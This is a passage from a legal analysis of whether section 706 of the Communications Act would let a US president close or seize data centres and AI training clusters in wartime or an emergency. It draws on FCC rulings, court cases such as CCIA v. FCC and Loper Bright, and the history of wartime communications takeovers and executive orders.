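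The owner of a data centre could cite that phrase in its favour, but it comes from a discussion of the FCC's regulatory mission, and the court was not asking what counts as a facility for wire communication. The same opinion describes computer services as "intimately related" to the communications industry.

The FCC's dividing line soon failed because so many new products were hybrids. In 1976 it began a second inquiry, in which it stopped trying to sort services by the kind of processing they involved. Instead, it separated basic transmission from "enhanced services", which meant almost anything that used a carrier's lines and added computing. The definition lasted for decades. The version in the FCC's *Furnishing of enhanced services and customer-premises equipment* (2005) covered services that act on the format or content of a customer's information, supply different or restructured information,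 or "involve subscriber interaction with stored information". Most of what a cloud company sells today would fit that definition.

The FCC decided not to regulate enhanced services as common carriage, but it still claimed "ancillary" jurisdiction over them because they were incidental to communication by wire. Ancillary jurisdiction is a looser authority over matters that fall within the Act's general terms but outside its detailed rules for carriers.

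The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the whole scheme in *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (*CCIA v. FCC*, 1982). This is probably the government's best precedent. The court accepted that a service could combine communications with data processing, fall outside the rules for common carriers, and still meet the Act's definition of wire communication. It reached the same result for equipment on a customer's premises, which by then included computer terminals as well as telephones. If a terminal at one end of a line is apparatus incidental to wire communication, it is hard to see why a server at the other end is not.

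The decision has weaknesses as a precedent for seizure. The orders the court upheld all applied to telephone companies. AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, and carriers had to stop bundling equipment with their lines. Nobody asked the court to let the FCC give orders to a firm that only ran computers. The court also asked whether the FCC's view of its own jurisdiction was reasonable, which is an easier test to meet than whether it was right. Finally, an argument about data centres would depend on why an enhanced service is "incidental" to transmission, which the court explained in only a few lines.

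### Equipment that has finished communicating

In 2005 the same court read the definition more narrowly. The FCC had ordered manufacturers to ensure that digital television receivers, including computers that could pick up broadcasts, recognised a "broadcast flag". This was a code in the signal that would stop the device from passing a programme on over the internet. The FCC argued that a receiver is apparatus for the receipt of communications, which the definition expressly covers.

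The judges rejected this as "completely implausible" in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw), noting that the flag had no effect until after the broadcast had arrived. They held that the FCC could, at most, regulate receiving equipment while it was "engaged in communication". They added, quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes".

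This is a problem for a government that wants to seize the servers, because a server working on a request it has received looks a lot like a television that has finished receiving a programme. An order about what the server computes, or who may use its chips, would mostly concern what happens between communications.

The court also relied on a case about the Sears Tower in Chicago. Residents had asked the FCC to halt construction because the skyscraper would cause ghost images on their television sets. Another appeals court held that the FCC did not gain power over a building merely because the building affected communications. By the same reasoning, the government would have to show more than that the internet would work badly without a particular data centre.

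The broadcast flag ruling concerned an agency's rules in peacetime, so it does not bind a court interpreting the wire clause in a war. But the judges were interpreting the same definition that the clause uses. Their test is hard to apply directly to the clause because it depends on what a device is doing at a given moment, while the clause is about what a facility is for. A telephone exchange is still a facility for wire communication when nobody is calling. It may be more useful to compare what the machines mainly do. A router mainly communicates, a web server both communicates and computes, and an AI chip in a training run mostly computes.

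### The 1996 categories and the end of deference

In 1996 Congress wrote a version of the FCC's distinction into the Act. "Telecommunications service" and "information service" roughly correspond to the old categories of basic transmission and enhanced services. The dispute then became which category internet access belongs in. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that the FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, reversed them in 2018 and moved to reinstate them in April 2024. Courts had upheld the FCC's earlier changes of position under *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

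The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did so for broadband on January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*, and set aside the 2024 rules. Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that broadband providers "offer only an 'information service'".

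After *Loper Bright*, the FCC cannot settle by declaration whether data centres are facilities for wire communication. A legal opinion from the Attorney General would not bind a court either. A court today could accept that the view the D.C. Circuit upheld in 1982 was reasonable and still think it wrong. The 1982 decision keeps some authority, because the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening earlier cases decided under the old approach of deferring to agencies. The D.C. Circuit's broadcast flag ruling is stronger precedent, because the judges rejected the FCC's reading when agencies could still ask for deference.

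The Sixth Circuit's ruling narrows the priority clause most. If broadband is purely an information service, an internet provider is not acting as a carrier when it handles broadband traffic, so the president has no carrier to give the order to. The clause may still cover some dedicated lines into a data centre, but probably not the broadband connections that most people use to reach it.

The wire clause does not depend on those categories, and the ruling did not change the signals that a broadband provider's cables carry. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on communications policy, makes a similar distinction in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, noting that courts have treated broadband as "communications", and so within the FCC's general jurisdiction, while denying that it is telecommunications. An internet provider's switching centre is therefore about as exposed to the wire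 clause as it was before 2025.

The ruling could still hurt the government's case indirectly. A narrower role for the FCC weakens Opderbeck's concern that broad jurisdiction over the internet would expand a president's emergency powers, at least where those powers depend on FCC rules. The 1996 definition of an information service also refers to storing and processing information "via telecommunications". A data centre owner could argue that Congress was distinguishing the processing from the transmission that carries it. The government would answer that Congress did not change the older definition of wire communication.

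### What the FCC has claimed since 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration asked the FCC, in its AI Action Plan, to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, later said at a conference that the agency had some authority under section 253 if a state or local law prohibited the deployment of "modern infrastructure".

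Public Knowledge objects that section 253 protects telecommunications services and does not mention modern infrastructure. It calls AI the "quintessential" information service, but suggests that AI may no longer be even that. An information service has to reach its users by telecommunications, and AI reaches them over broadband, which has counted as an information service since the Sixth Circuit's ruling. Public Knowledge also cites the broadcast flag ruling to argue that the FCC has no ancillary jurisdiction over AI.

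Lawrence Spiwak, the president of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, would like a single national policy on AI instead of 50 state ones, but he thinks it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could use the Act to override state AI laws. He points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the FCC's power to override state law is mostly about barriers to telecommunications services. He also warns that stretching the Act this way could vastly expand the agency's powers. Since he supports the policy and Public Knowledge opposes it, their agreement on the law makes this reading somewhat more credible.

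Their dispute with the FCC is about regulation and state law, so it does not decide what the wire clause covers, but the idea behind it also applies to that clause. If AI is something people reach through communications, then a building that produces AI is not a communications facility just because it has a connection.

The FCC came closer to data centres themselves in *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal it adopted on April 30. The proposal concerns companies on the agency's "Covered List", which names communications equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC had already revoked the operating authority of four companies with ties to the Chinese government, including China Telecom's American arm, and appeals courts had upheld those decisions. But the revocations did not extend to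 the companies' affiliates, which could still rely on a blanket permission the FCC gave all domestic carriers in 1999.

The FCC proposed to take that permission away from every company on the list and its affiliates. It also asked whether it should prohibit interconnection with any facilities they own or operate, "including Points of Presence (PoPs) and data centers". A point of presence is a site where a network keeps equipment to connect to other networks.

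The legal basis for this is narrower than a claim to authority over data centres. The FCC relied on its power to refuse authority to carriers, and on section 201(b) of the Act, which requires carriers' practices to be just and reasonable. It reasoned that a carrier acts unreasonably if it connects to a company that the FCC has excluded on security grounds. Such an order would apply to the carrier, and the data centre would lose its connection without receiving an order itself. The FCC also raised a broader ban on any dealings between the listed companies and holders of many kinds of FCC licence, and asked the public whether it had the legal authority to impose one.

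A government lawyer could cite the proposal as evidence that data centres are now places where networks connect, and that the FCC considers those connections within its authority. The proposal gives much less support for treating the machines that do the computing as facilities for wire communication.

### Would a court want clearer words?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before reading a statute to give the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power station emissions, but the earlier remark about elephants and mouseholes expresses much the same idea.

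An owner would argue that the doctrine clearly applies here. A few large cloud companies run the computers on which hospitals, banks and government agencies depend, and investment in AI data centres is now large enough to affect national economic growth. A court might well doubt that Congress gave the president control of this industry in 1942 through a phrase about wire communication.

The government could reasonably reply that in many major questions cases, the doubt was whether Congress had granted that kind of power at all. The wire clause expressly grants a president the extraordinary power to close private facilities or put a department in charge of them, and the only doubt is which facilities it covers. Congress also expected the president to use the clause in war or under the threat of it, when courts have traditionally deferred more to the executive.

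Courts have not settled how far the major questions doctrine applies to a president acting under an emergency law. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency statute that lets a president "regulate" imports does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

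A court might never need to decide whether the major questions doctrine applies. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Sixth Circuit did not address the doctrine because it had already ruled against the FCC on the meaning of the statute. A judge who thinks the best reading of the wire clause excludes servers could do the same. The doctrine would matter most to a judge who found the text evenly balanced, and it would probably be a stronger argument against an order to take over every large AI site in the country than against an order to close one exchange.

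### Four facilities, ranked

The ranking below is original analysis based on the statute and the cases above. No court has ruled on any of these facilities, and the ranking applies only if a president has validly proclaimed that a state or threat of war exists.

An internet exchange has the strongest claim to be a facility for wire communication. It is a set of switches used almost solely to pass traffic between separate networks. The statutory definition includes forwarding, and an exchange forwards data without altering its content, much like the message switching that the FCC treated as communication from the start. The broadcast flag ruling does not exclude exchanges, because their switches are always engaged in communication. A member of Congress from 1942 would probably see an internet exchange as a kind of telephone exchange. Some exchanges belong to non-profit associations that are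 not carriers, but the wire clause does not require a carrier. The main difficulty is practical, because an exchange may consist of a few racks in someone else's building, and the power to take the racks does not necessarily extend to the building.

A carrier hotel is a **shared building where networks interconnect**. The room where tenants join their cables qualifies for the same reasons as an exchange, and so does the equipment that telephone and internet companies keep in the building. It is less clear whether the clause covers other tenants, such as banks and software firms that keep their own servers in locked cages. The government would argue that these servers are part of the building's "apparatus and equipment". The tenants would argue that each cage is a separate facility, and they would probably win. If a telephone company had rented one floor of an office block in 1942, the wire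 clause would have let the government take over the telephone exchange on that floor, but almost certainly not a law firm upstairs.

A **cloud region serving web traffic** is the closest case. A cloud region is a group of data centres that one company runs as a unit. There is a good argument that its routers, the machines that distribute incoming requests and the caches that hold copies of popular pages are incidental to transmission. The ordinary servers are harder to classify. They receive requests and deliver replies, which the 1982 decision supports treating as part of wire communication. But the same servers may also run payrolls and store hospital records, and if a court asked which function predominated, as the FCC once did with hybrid services, the answer would often be computing.

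The company may not be able to separate the two kinds of work, because its software moves customers' jobs from one machine to another. The government could then argue that the region is a single facility and that controlling the communications requires controlling everything in it. The owner could respond that an order covering so much ordinary computing goes well beyond wire communication. The network equipment is probably covered and the servers probably are not, but a court could reasonably disagree about the servers.

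An **AI training cluster with few outside users** is the hardest kind of data centre to classify as a facility for wire communication. Training data comes in, the chips work on it for weeks, and a finished model goes out. The fibre connection and the router behind it are equipment for wire communication, so a president could probably cut the site off. But the chips do not forward or deliver anyone's messages, and the little outside traffic exists to serve the computing. To seize the chips, the government would have to rely on the signals that pass between them, an argument that also covers laptops, or say that they are part of the "apparatus and equipment" of a communications facility, which would treat a cluster worth billions of dollars as an accessory to its internet connection. The demand for clearer words from Congress would also be strongest for this kind of data centre.

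A cluster's position in the ranking could change once training ends, because the company may then use the same chips to answer questions from millions of people. The site would then receive requests and deliver replies much as a cloud region does. Some sites train models and answer questions at the same time, in proportions that vary from week to week. It would be strange if the government's power to seize a building depended on how it was used that week, so a court might look at what the owner built the site to do, or at how the owner has used it over a longer period.

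## Whether the radio clause reaches computers

A president can use the radio clause in a proclaimed national emergency, and presidents have declared dozens of those since 1976, mostly to impose sanctions. If the clause covered ordinary computers, a president who deemed it necessary for national security could put a government department in charge of a data centre after a flood or a banking crisis, even without a threat of war.

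### The argument from stray emissions

Any electric current that changes quickly gives off some radio energy. The chips in a server switch currents on and off billions of times a second, and the wiring around them acts as a weak, unintended antenna. A server is therefore literally "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", the phrase in the radio clause that Paller relied on.

The FCC already regulates these emissions under 47 C.F.R. Part 15, which treats a computer as a "digital device" and limits the strength of its stray signals. The limits are looser for business equipment than for home equipment. If a device causes harmful interference, its operator must switch it off if the FCC orders it. A government lawyer could argue that a server is a "device" within the radio clause, and that the clause lets a president suspend or amend Part 15.

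That is probably right, but suspending Part 15 would only allow a company's servers to make more radio noise. A president might try to amend the limits so that no server could meet them, which would amount to an order to switch the servers off. But subsection (g) rules out any amendment that the FCC could not lawfully make itself, and the authority over such devices that Congress gave the FCC in 1968 concerns interference with radio. A limit designed to stop AI training would have nothing to do with interference. To close or seize a server hall, a president would need one of the clause's other two powers.

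### What "any such station or device" means

Congress put all three powers in one sentence. The power over rules covers every station or device that emits electromagnetic radiation, while the power to close covers only radio stations and devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The power to use or control covers "any such station or device".

To fall within the closure power, a device must also emit between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles. A processor running at 3 gigahertz operates at 3,000 megacycles, well within that range, but the navigation requirement protects servers. Part 15 sets its limits for business equipment at a distance of ten metres, and a radio signal's field strength falls roughly in proportion to distance. At five miles, a server's emissions would be about 800 times weaker than a level that is already low, and the building's walls would weaken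 them further. Thousands of servers together emit more than one does, but the clause refers to "any device", not to a building full of them.

The radio clause requires only that a device be suitable for navigation, so the government would not have to show that anyone meant it to guide aircraft. By contrast, the FCC's definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, describe aeronautical radionavigation as a service "intended for the benefit and for the safe operation of aircraft". Still, a device does not meet the clause's requirement if its signal is too weak to detect from five miles away.

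The heat that a missile might use to find a data centre is infrared radiation, whose frequency is far above the clause's upper limit of 100,000 megacycles. The laser light that carries data through optical fibre is also above the limit, at nearly 2,000 times that frequency.

Seizure is harder to rule out, because the power to seize depends on what "such" refers to. On the narrow reading, it refers to the equipment covered by the closure power, so a government department could take over a radio station or a navigational beacon but not a server. On the broad reading, it refers to the start of the sentence, which covers all "stations or devices" that can emit electromagnetic radiation. The government could then seize every machine in a server hall during any proclaimed national emergency, along with every phone, car and microwave oven in the country.

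The broad reading has some support in the text. "Station or device" closely matches the earlier "stations or devices". Congress also promised compensation for use or control but not for closure, so it may have been willing to let the government take over a wider range of equipment than it could shut down.

The narrow reading is still more natural, because courts usually connect a word like "such" to the nearest phrase that makes sense, which here is the closure power. The broad reading also has the odd result that a president could not order a server closed but could put a department in charge of it, and the department could then switch it off.

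### The 1951 amendment

The 1934 version of the clause covered radio stations but not other devices. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials worried that bomber crews could find a city by tuning in to its AM radio station. According to museum.tv, a crew near New York could have chosen from more than a dozen strong stations, and the federal government sold maps of the transmitter towers for a couple of dollars. In December 1950, three days after proclaiming a national emergency during the Korean War, President Truman asked Congress for power to control stations whose signals might guide enemy planes (*Authority To Control Radio Television In Case Of War*, Wanganui Chronicle, 1950).

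Senator Ed Johnson introduced a bill at the Defense Department's request, and the Senate Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee held hearings on it from late January to late February (*Emergency control of electromagnetic radiating devices*, 1951). Osbon (1951) reported in *Radio-TV Control* that the bill would have let a president control broadcasting and other emissions whenever he "deems it advisable in the interest of national security". Broadcasters thought this dangerously loose and said the existing clause already covered their stations.

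The existing clause did not cover everything the military was worried about. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) reported that George Sterling, an FCC commissioner, told the committee the law was inadequate for "equipment not primarily intended for radio communication purposes" that might still guide an enemy. His testimony helps the government's case because it suggests that Congress meant the amendment to cover some machines that are not radios.

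In February 1951, the committee's staff drafted a substitute that was almost identical to today's clause but lacked its navigation limit. It would have let a president close "any device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles", a description that a modern server would meet.

The manufacturers objected to such a broad power. One of their witnesses, a Dr Baker, said that an enemy could pick up a powerful broadcasting station from up to several thousand miles away, though with large errors in direction. He called ordinary radio receivers "incidental radiators" and said they were worthless for homing because their emissions were weak and erratic and came from no clear point. His point about weak signals also applies to a data centre, although a data centre has a fixed address, unlike scattered household radios.

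David Smith of Philco, an electronics company, suggested covering only devices whose emissions carried more than half a mile. By March the committee was considering a limit of five, ten or 50 miles, according to Broadcasting Telecasting's *Signal Control* (1951). Congress set the distance at five miles when it enacted the measure in October as Public Law 200.

These changes are the best evidence for the narrow reading of "such". The February draft contained the words "any such station or device", but it hardly mattered then which part of the sentence they referred to, since both parts covered nearly every device that emits radio energy. Congress then added the navigation limit to the closure power but did not change the words about use or control. On the broad reading, the new limit would have protected a household television from closure but not from seizure, a strange way to answer the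 manufacturers' objection.

Another proposal that spring, from Justin Miller, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, would have defined "radio" in the Act to include incidental emissions from devices not mainly meant for communication. Congress did not adopt the definition, which makes it a little harder to argue that a server's stray emissions turn it into a "station for radio communication", although courts give limited weight to proposals that Congress passed over.

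### CONELRAD

Truman used the new clause within seven weeks. In December 1951 he ordered the FCC to plan how to stop radio signals from guiding enemy aircraft and missiles during an attack, according to the Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 10312*. The order did not let the FCC control programme content, take over stations or remove their equipment. Stations that had to stop broadcasting could resume as soon as national security allowed.

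The resulting plan was called CONELRAD, short for "Control of Electromagnetic Radiation". During an alert, participating AM stations would switch to 640 or 1240 kilocycles, and the rest would go silent. With so many stations sharing two frequencies, a bomber crew would have had trouble following any one of them, but the public could still hear official instructions. More than 1,000 stations had volunteered by December 1952, according to a White House announcement quoted by the Truman Library (1952). The government replaced the system in August 1963. By then, according to an encyclopaedia article on *CONELRAD*, long-range missiles had made a bomber attack less likely, and bombers had better ways to navigate.

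The order also gives an early official view of what the clause covered. Truman defined "station" to include any station for radio communication "and also" any device usable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Those are the two kinds of equipment in the closure power, and neither includes ordinary electrical devices. But Truman was delegating only the authority the FCC needed for this plan, so the order does not prove he thought the clause covered nothing else. President Nixon revoked the order in 1969.

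### Bendix and the courts

*Bendix Aviation Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1959) is of very little help in working out what section 706 covers, though some writers cite it as a decision on the section. In April 1958 the FCC reserved several radio frequency bands for the government, at the request of the defence mobilisation office and without public notice. Bendix had wanted to use one of the frequencies to test a system for preventing mid-air collisions, and airlines had already installed navigation radar that used another.

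The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. Judge Danaher's opinion relied on section 305 of the Act, which lets the president assign frequencies to the government's own stations, and on the FCC's ordinary power to make rules. The opinion cites the war-powers section only in a footnote, for comparison, and describes it as expanding the president's authority to "reach and control even already licensed stations and facilities". Conaty's article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls *Bendix* one of the few decisions that directly address the priority clause, but the opinion never discusses that clause.

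The footnote was not part of the court's reasoning, so neither side could rely on it much. An owner might point out that it refers to licensed stations, whereas nobody needs an FCC licence to run a server.

*Bendix* would help the government more as an example of judicial deference to the executive. The executive branch said that national defence required the change and that the reasons were secret. The judges had the documents delivered under seal, then decided they did not need to read them. A court that took the same approach today might accept a president's claim that an emergency made a seizure necessary. It would still have to decide whether a server is a "station or device" within the clause, which is a question of statutory meaning, not military secrets.

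### The radio links around a data centre

The radio clause covers a satellite dish on a data centre's roof, a microwave dish that sends data to another building, and a mobile phone mast beside the site, because each is a station for radio communication. A president could close or take over all three.

An owner could try to narrow even this power by arguing that the words about navigation apply to stations as well as devices. The grammar allows this reading because a comma separates those words from both. An editorial note in the U.S. Code also gives it some support, saying that the amendment concerned radio facilities "of all kinds which might be useful to an enemy for navigational purposes". A narrow microwave beam between two rooftops might then fall outside the clause. But Truman's order treated stations as a separate category, and the committee considered the distance limit as a way to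 restrict devices. A court would probably hold that the clause covers a radio station whether or not anyone could navigate by it.

The power also covers a station's "apparatus and equipment". Officials who took over a satellite dish could claim the modem and radio equipment that run it, even if these were in a rack in the server hall. They might also try to claim the servers that use the link. That claim would be plausible for a few machines that mainly process the satellite's signals, but much less so for a hall of AI chips that would work just as well without the dish.

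Closing the radio links would rarely isolate a large data centre. These sites usually have several fibre connections, often from different carriers and along different routes, and keep radio links mainly as backups or for special purposes. Some trading firms, for example, send orders between data centres by microwave because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. Without those links, the orders would arrive a few thousandths of a second later, but the data centres would stay online. A remote site that depended on a satellite connection could lose contact altogether.

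A wider order could do more damage by cutting off customers. If a president closed the country's mobile networks, as Joyce thinks the clause allows, people could no longer reach a cloud company's servers from their phones unless they had Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi routers also use radio, so a president could in theory order them closed, although enforcing that in millions of homes would be close to impossible. Customers with wired connections could carry on as before, since a president would need the wire clause to cut the fibre. An AI company could also continue a training run inside its own building.

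## How presidents and agencies have used and interpreted the power

The emergency powers in section 706 are older than the Communications Act. Presidents used them, or powers much like them, over radio stations, telephone lines and undersea cables in the two world wars. This history shows what Congress and the White House thought the words meant, and what happened to companies when the government took control of them. It cannot show directly whether the section covers data centres, which did not yet exist.

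### Radio under the Navy

The Radio Act of 1912 required radio stations to have a licence. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, each licence let the president close the station in time of war, public peril or disaster, or let the government use or control it in return for just compensation. Much of today's radio clause was already in place in 1912, including the power to act in a disaster unrelated to war.

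President Wilson used this power on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. He did not need a new law from Congress first. He ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest. Opderbeck describes this as nationalising all the country's radio stations.

The episode shows that a president could take over a whole branch of communications at once under a standing emergency power. It is a poor guide to data centres, though, because the power was a condition of a radio licence. In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress moved the emergency power over stations into a separate section, which the U.S. Code lists as the forerunner of the present radio clause. The power no longer depended on the terms of a licence but still covered only radio.

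### The takeover of 1918

Wilson had no similar power over telephones and telegraphs, so Congress gave him one in a joint resolution approved on July 16, 1918. For the rest of the war, he could take possession of "any telegraph, telephone, marine cable, or radio system or systems", or any part of one, if he thought it necessary for national security or defence. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) reprints the resolution and the two proclamations that Wilson issued under it.

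Six days later, Wilson took over all the telephone and telegraph systems in the country, effective at midnight on July 31. He put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge. On November 2, nine days before the armistice, he also put American companies' undersea cable systems under Burleson's control. The government returned the telephone and telegraph lines to their owners at the end of July 1919, after Congress voted to end government control.

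Very little changed inside the companies on the first day. Wilson's proclamation told owners, managers, directors and employees to carry on as usual, in their companies' names, until Burleson ordered otherwise. The companies could go on paying their regular dividends and the interest on their bonds, but they needed Burleson's approval to renew or extend their debts. In law, every system passed into Burleson's possession at midnight "without further act or notice", so he did not have to send anyone to occupy the buildings.

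A government department could take over a data centre in much the same way. It could keep the company's staff working and give them instructions, so it would not need its own engineers on site at first. Customers might not notice until the department ordered a change.

The takeover is weaker evidence of what section 706 covers, because it rested on a different law. Wilson's proclamations also cited "all other powers thereto me enabling", but he evidently did not want to depend on those alone. The 1918 resolution named four industries and covered whole "systems", whereas the wire clause covers any "facility or station for wire communication". The wire clause is broader in that it is not limited to named industries, but it focuses on particular installations. The 1918 wording would therefore better support taking over a cloud company's entire national network.

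The legal challenges to the takeover mostly failed, but they concerned telephone and telegraph companies, which the resolution named. The judges did not have to decide whether it also covered some newer kind of business.

### The gap in the 1934 Act

The Communications Act brought radio, telephones and telegraphs under one agency but did not give the president equal power over them. The original section, as printed by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, already contained the priority clause and the ban on obstructing communications by force. Its radio clause had the same triggers as today, from war to "other national emergency", but the section gave the president no power to close or take over a telephone exchange, a telegraph office or a cable station.

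In wartime, then, a president could have given military calls priority on a telephone company's lines and sent troops to protect the lines from attack, but could not have taken them over. The 1918 resolution was no longer in force. If data centres had existed in 1934, the government could have claimed their radio equipment but would have had no argument under this section for seizing their cables.

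The original radio clause also did not require the president to deem closure or control necessary for national security or defence. That requirement first appeared in the January 1942 wire clause, and Congress added it to the radio clause in a 1951 rewrite.

### Roosevelt's wartime orders

On September 24, 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War, President Roosevelt set up the Defense Communications Board, which studied and planned how to run the country's communications in a war. Its five members were the chairman of the FCC, the heads of Army and Navy communications, and an assistant secretary from each of the State and Treasury departments.

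Roosevelt used section 706 on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when he issued Executive Order 8964. The order covered the use and control of radio stations and priority for important communications, according to the notes in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code. It therefore drew on both the radio clause and the priority clause. A week later, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reported that Roosevelt had chosen to exercise his powers over radio through the Board.

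These orders show that a president can put the section into effect within days if officials have planned for it, and that the power can pass quickly to a small committee. They do not show that anyone in the government thought the section covered machines used mainly for something other than communication.

### Why Congress added wire facilities

The wire clause began as a House bill, H.R. 6263. The committee reported in favour of it on December 18, 1941, and it became law on January 26, 1942. The committee's report gives the best account of what the committee thought the clause would do.

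The committee wanted the president to have "in substance the same power" over wire that the Act already gave over radio. It pointed out that a single message might travel partly by radio and partly by wire, and that either could replace the other if one failed. A president who controlled only one would not have effective control of communications. The committee also specified that "wire" included cables.

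The committee's other main reason was speed. The armed forces might need to close or use a particular line at once, and ordinary contracts took time to negotiate. There were several thousand independent telephone companies, besides the telegraph and cable companies. The committee did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate, but it did not want the government to need each company's agreement first.

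The speed argument still makes sense for a carrier hotel, where officials might have to deal with dozens of tenants. It is less persuasive for a hyperscale data centre, because a single company runs it and officials could telephone that company. But if the company refused to cooperate, officials might still want a power that did not depend on its consent.

The most useful passage for a government lawyer today is about private networks. The committee gave as one of the reasons for the bill that thousands of miles of wire belonged to "non-common-carrier companies which are engaged in other businesses", so it must have expected the clause to cover those lines. This is a good answer to the argument that the wire clause covers only the kind of facility that the FCC regulates, and suggests that a cloud company's private fibre network could fall within the clause even though the company is not a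 carrier.

The passage is much less helpful on servers. A railway in 1941 might have had its own telephone line beside the track. The committee probably meant to let the president take over that line, but it is very unlikely to have thought the power also covered the locomotives. A cloud company could argue that its servers are like the locomotives, because they belong to the "other business" that the line serves. The government would reply that servers and networks depend on each other far more closely than trains and telephones did.

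The owner of a data centre could quote other parts of the report, where the committee wrote that no agency planned "to take over and operate communication systems in general" and that the president needed the power for use "in particular instances". The committee also denied endorsing government ownership or control as a general policy. An order to take over every large AI data centre in the country would not fit that description, though an order to take over one cable landing would fit it well. But the committee's assurances are not in the statute, and many judges today give little weight to a committee report if they think the statute's text is clear.

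The committee also rewrote the sentence on the time limit so that the limit covered closure and control. In the bill as introduced, the deadline of six months after the war or threat of war applied only to the suspension or amendment of FCC rules. Without the change, the government might have argued that it could keep a seized facility indefinitely. The radio clause still has the older sentence structure.

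The committee's text lacked the limits on the president that are now in subsection (g), so Congress must have added them in the five weeks before the bill became law. Congress had evidently become more cautious about the new power, even in the first weeks of the war.

Roosevelt used the new clause within six weeks, issuing Executive Order 9089 on the use, control and closing of wire facilities on March 6, 1942. The order is the closest precedent for a modern order under the wire clause, although wire facilities then were telephone, telegraph and cable lines.

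### The end of the wartime powers

Fighting ended in the summer of 1945, but Roosevelt's orders stayed in force for another year and a half. President Truman revoked them on February 24, 1947, and abolished the Board, by then called the Board of War Communications. Its property and records went to the FCC.

The legal state of war had still not ended. Congress therefore passed a law on July 25, 1947 that, for the purposes of this section, treated that day as the end of the war and of the two national emergencies Roosevelt had proclaimed in September 1939 and May 1941. Under the wire clause's six-month limit, any power left over from the war would have expired by late January 1948.

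A company whose data centre was seized could face a similar delay. The clause's deadline depends on when the "state or threat of war" ends, which may be well after the fighting stops. In the 1940s, Congress had to set that date by law.

### The claim that no president has used it

Roosevelt invoked Section 706's radio and priority clauses in December 1941 and its wire clause in March 1942. Truman used the radio clause again in 1951, when he delegated the authority behind the CONELRAD plan. Joyce is therefore wrong to write in the JURIST commentary that no president has invoked the section's war powers since Congress passed the Act in 1934. Earlier in the article, he describes the section more cautiously as "rarely (if ever) invoked".

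No president is publicly known to have used section 706 against the internet or a data centre. A president also invokes the section by giving messages priority or setting rules for the closure of stations, so counting only government takeovers of facilities would leave out other uses of the power.

Roosevelt's use of the section in a major war makes it harder for a data centre owner to dismiss it as a relic that nobody had taken seriously. But his orders concerned businesses that were plainly in communications, so they do little to rebut an owner's argument that a server hall is not a communications business.

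### Who may exercise the power now

After 1951, presidents mostly used executive orders to decide who would exercise these powers in a future crisis. President Eisenhower signed one such order, Executive Order 10705, in April 1957. Changes to it in 1970 gave the authority to the director of the Office of Telecommunications Policy, a White House office. President Carter revoked the order in March 1978.

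President Reagan divided up responsibility for emergency telecommunications again in April 1984, in the White House's *Executive Order 12472* (1984). According to The IT Law Wiki, the order assigned functions in war and peace to the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and several other bodies. The OSTP director's duties included directing the use of the section 706 powers if the president instructed it.

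President Obama replaced Reagan's order with *Executive Order 13618* on July 6, 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications*, the new order dissolved the National Communications System, which Reagan had used to coordinate the government's emergency communications, and moved much of its work to a new committee and the Department of Homeland Security.

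As Obama signed it, the order did not let anyone but the president use section 706. It directed the OSTP director and the president's homeland security adviser to make recommendations about the powers, and to monitor their use "in the event of any delegation". A later president added the delegation that appears in the current version.

President Trump added the delegation on December 7, 2020, in *Executive Order 13961*, which was mostly about keeping the government running in a disaster. It replaced the passage on recommendations with one that lets the OSTP director exercise the powers in subsections (a) and (c) to (e). The delegation leaves out subsection (b), so the president keeps the decision to send troops against people who obstruct communications.

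The president would therefore have to proclaim a state or threat of war and deem action necessary. The OSTP director could then choose a data centre and authorise a department to run it. The delegation also applies to any future law that is "the same or substantially the same", so it might survive if Congress replaced section 706 with something similar.

One line in the 2012 order could be read as a separate power to seize data centres, but it does not create one. It tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to meet priority communications needs through "commercial, Government, and privately owned communications resources, when appropriate". The order applies only as far as existing law allows, and a president cannot use an executive order to expand an act of Congress. The department could still buy capacity from a company or use an emergency power that another law gave it.

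Executive Order 13618 still appears to be in force. In the White House's *Executive Order 14146* (2025), issued on January 19, President Biden revoked most of Trump's 2020 order but kept the part that contained the delegation. Two months later, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, Trump ordered a review of all three orders, with recommendations due within 180 days. The U.S. Code still listed the delegation in March 2026.

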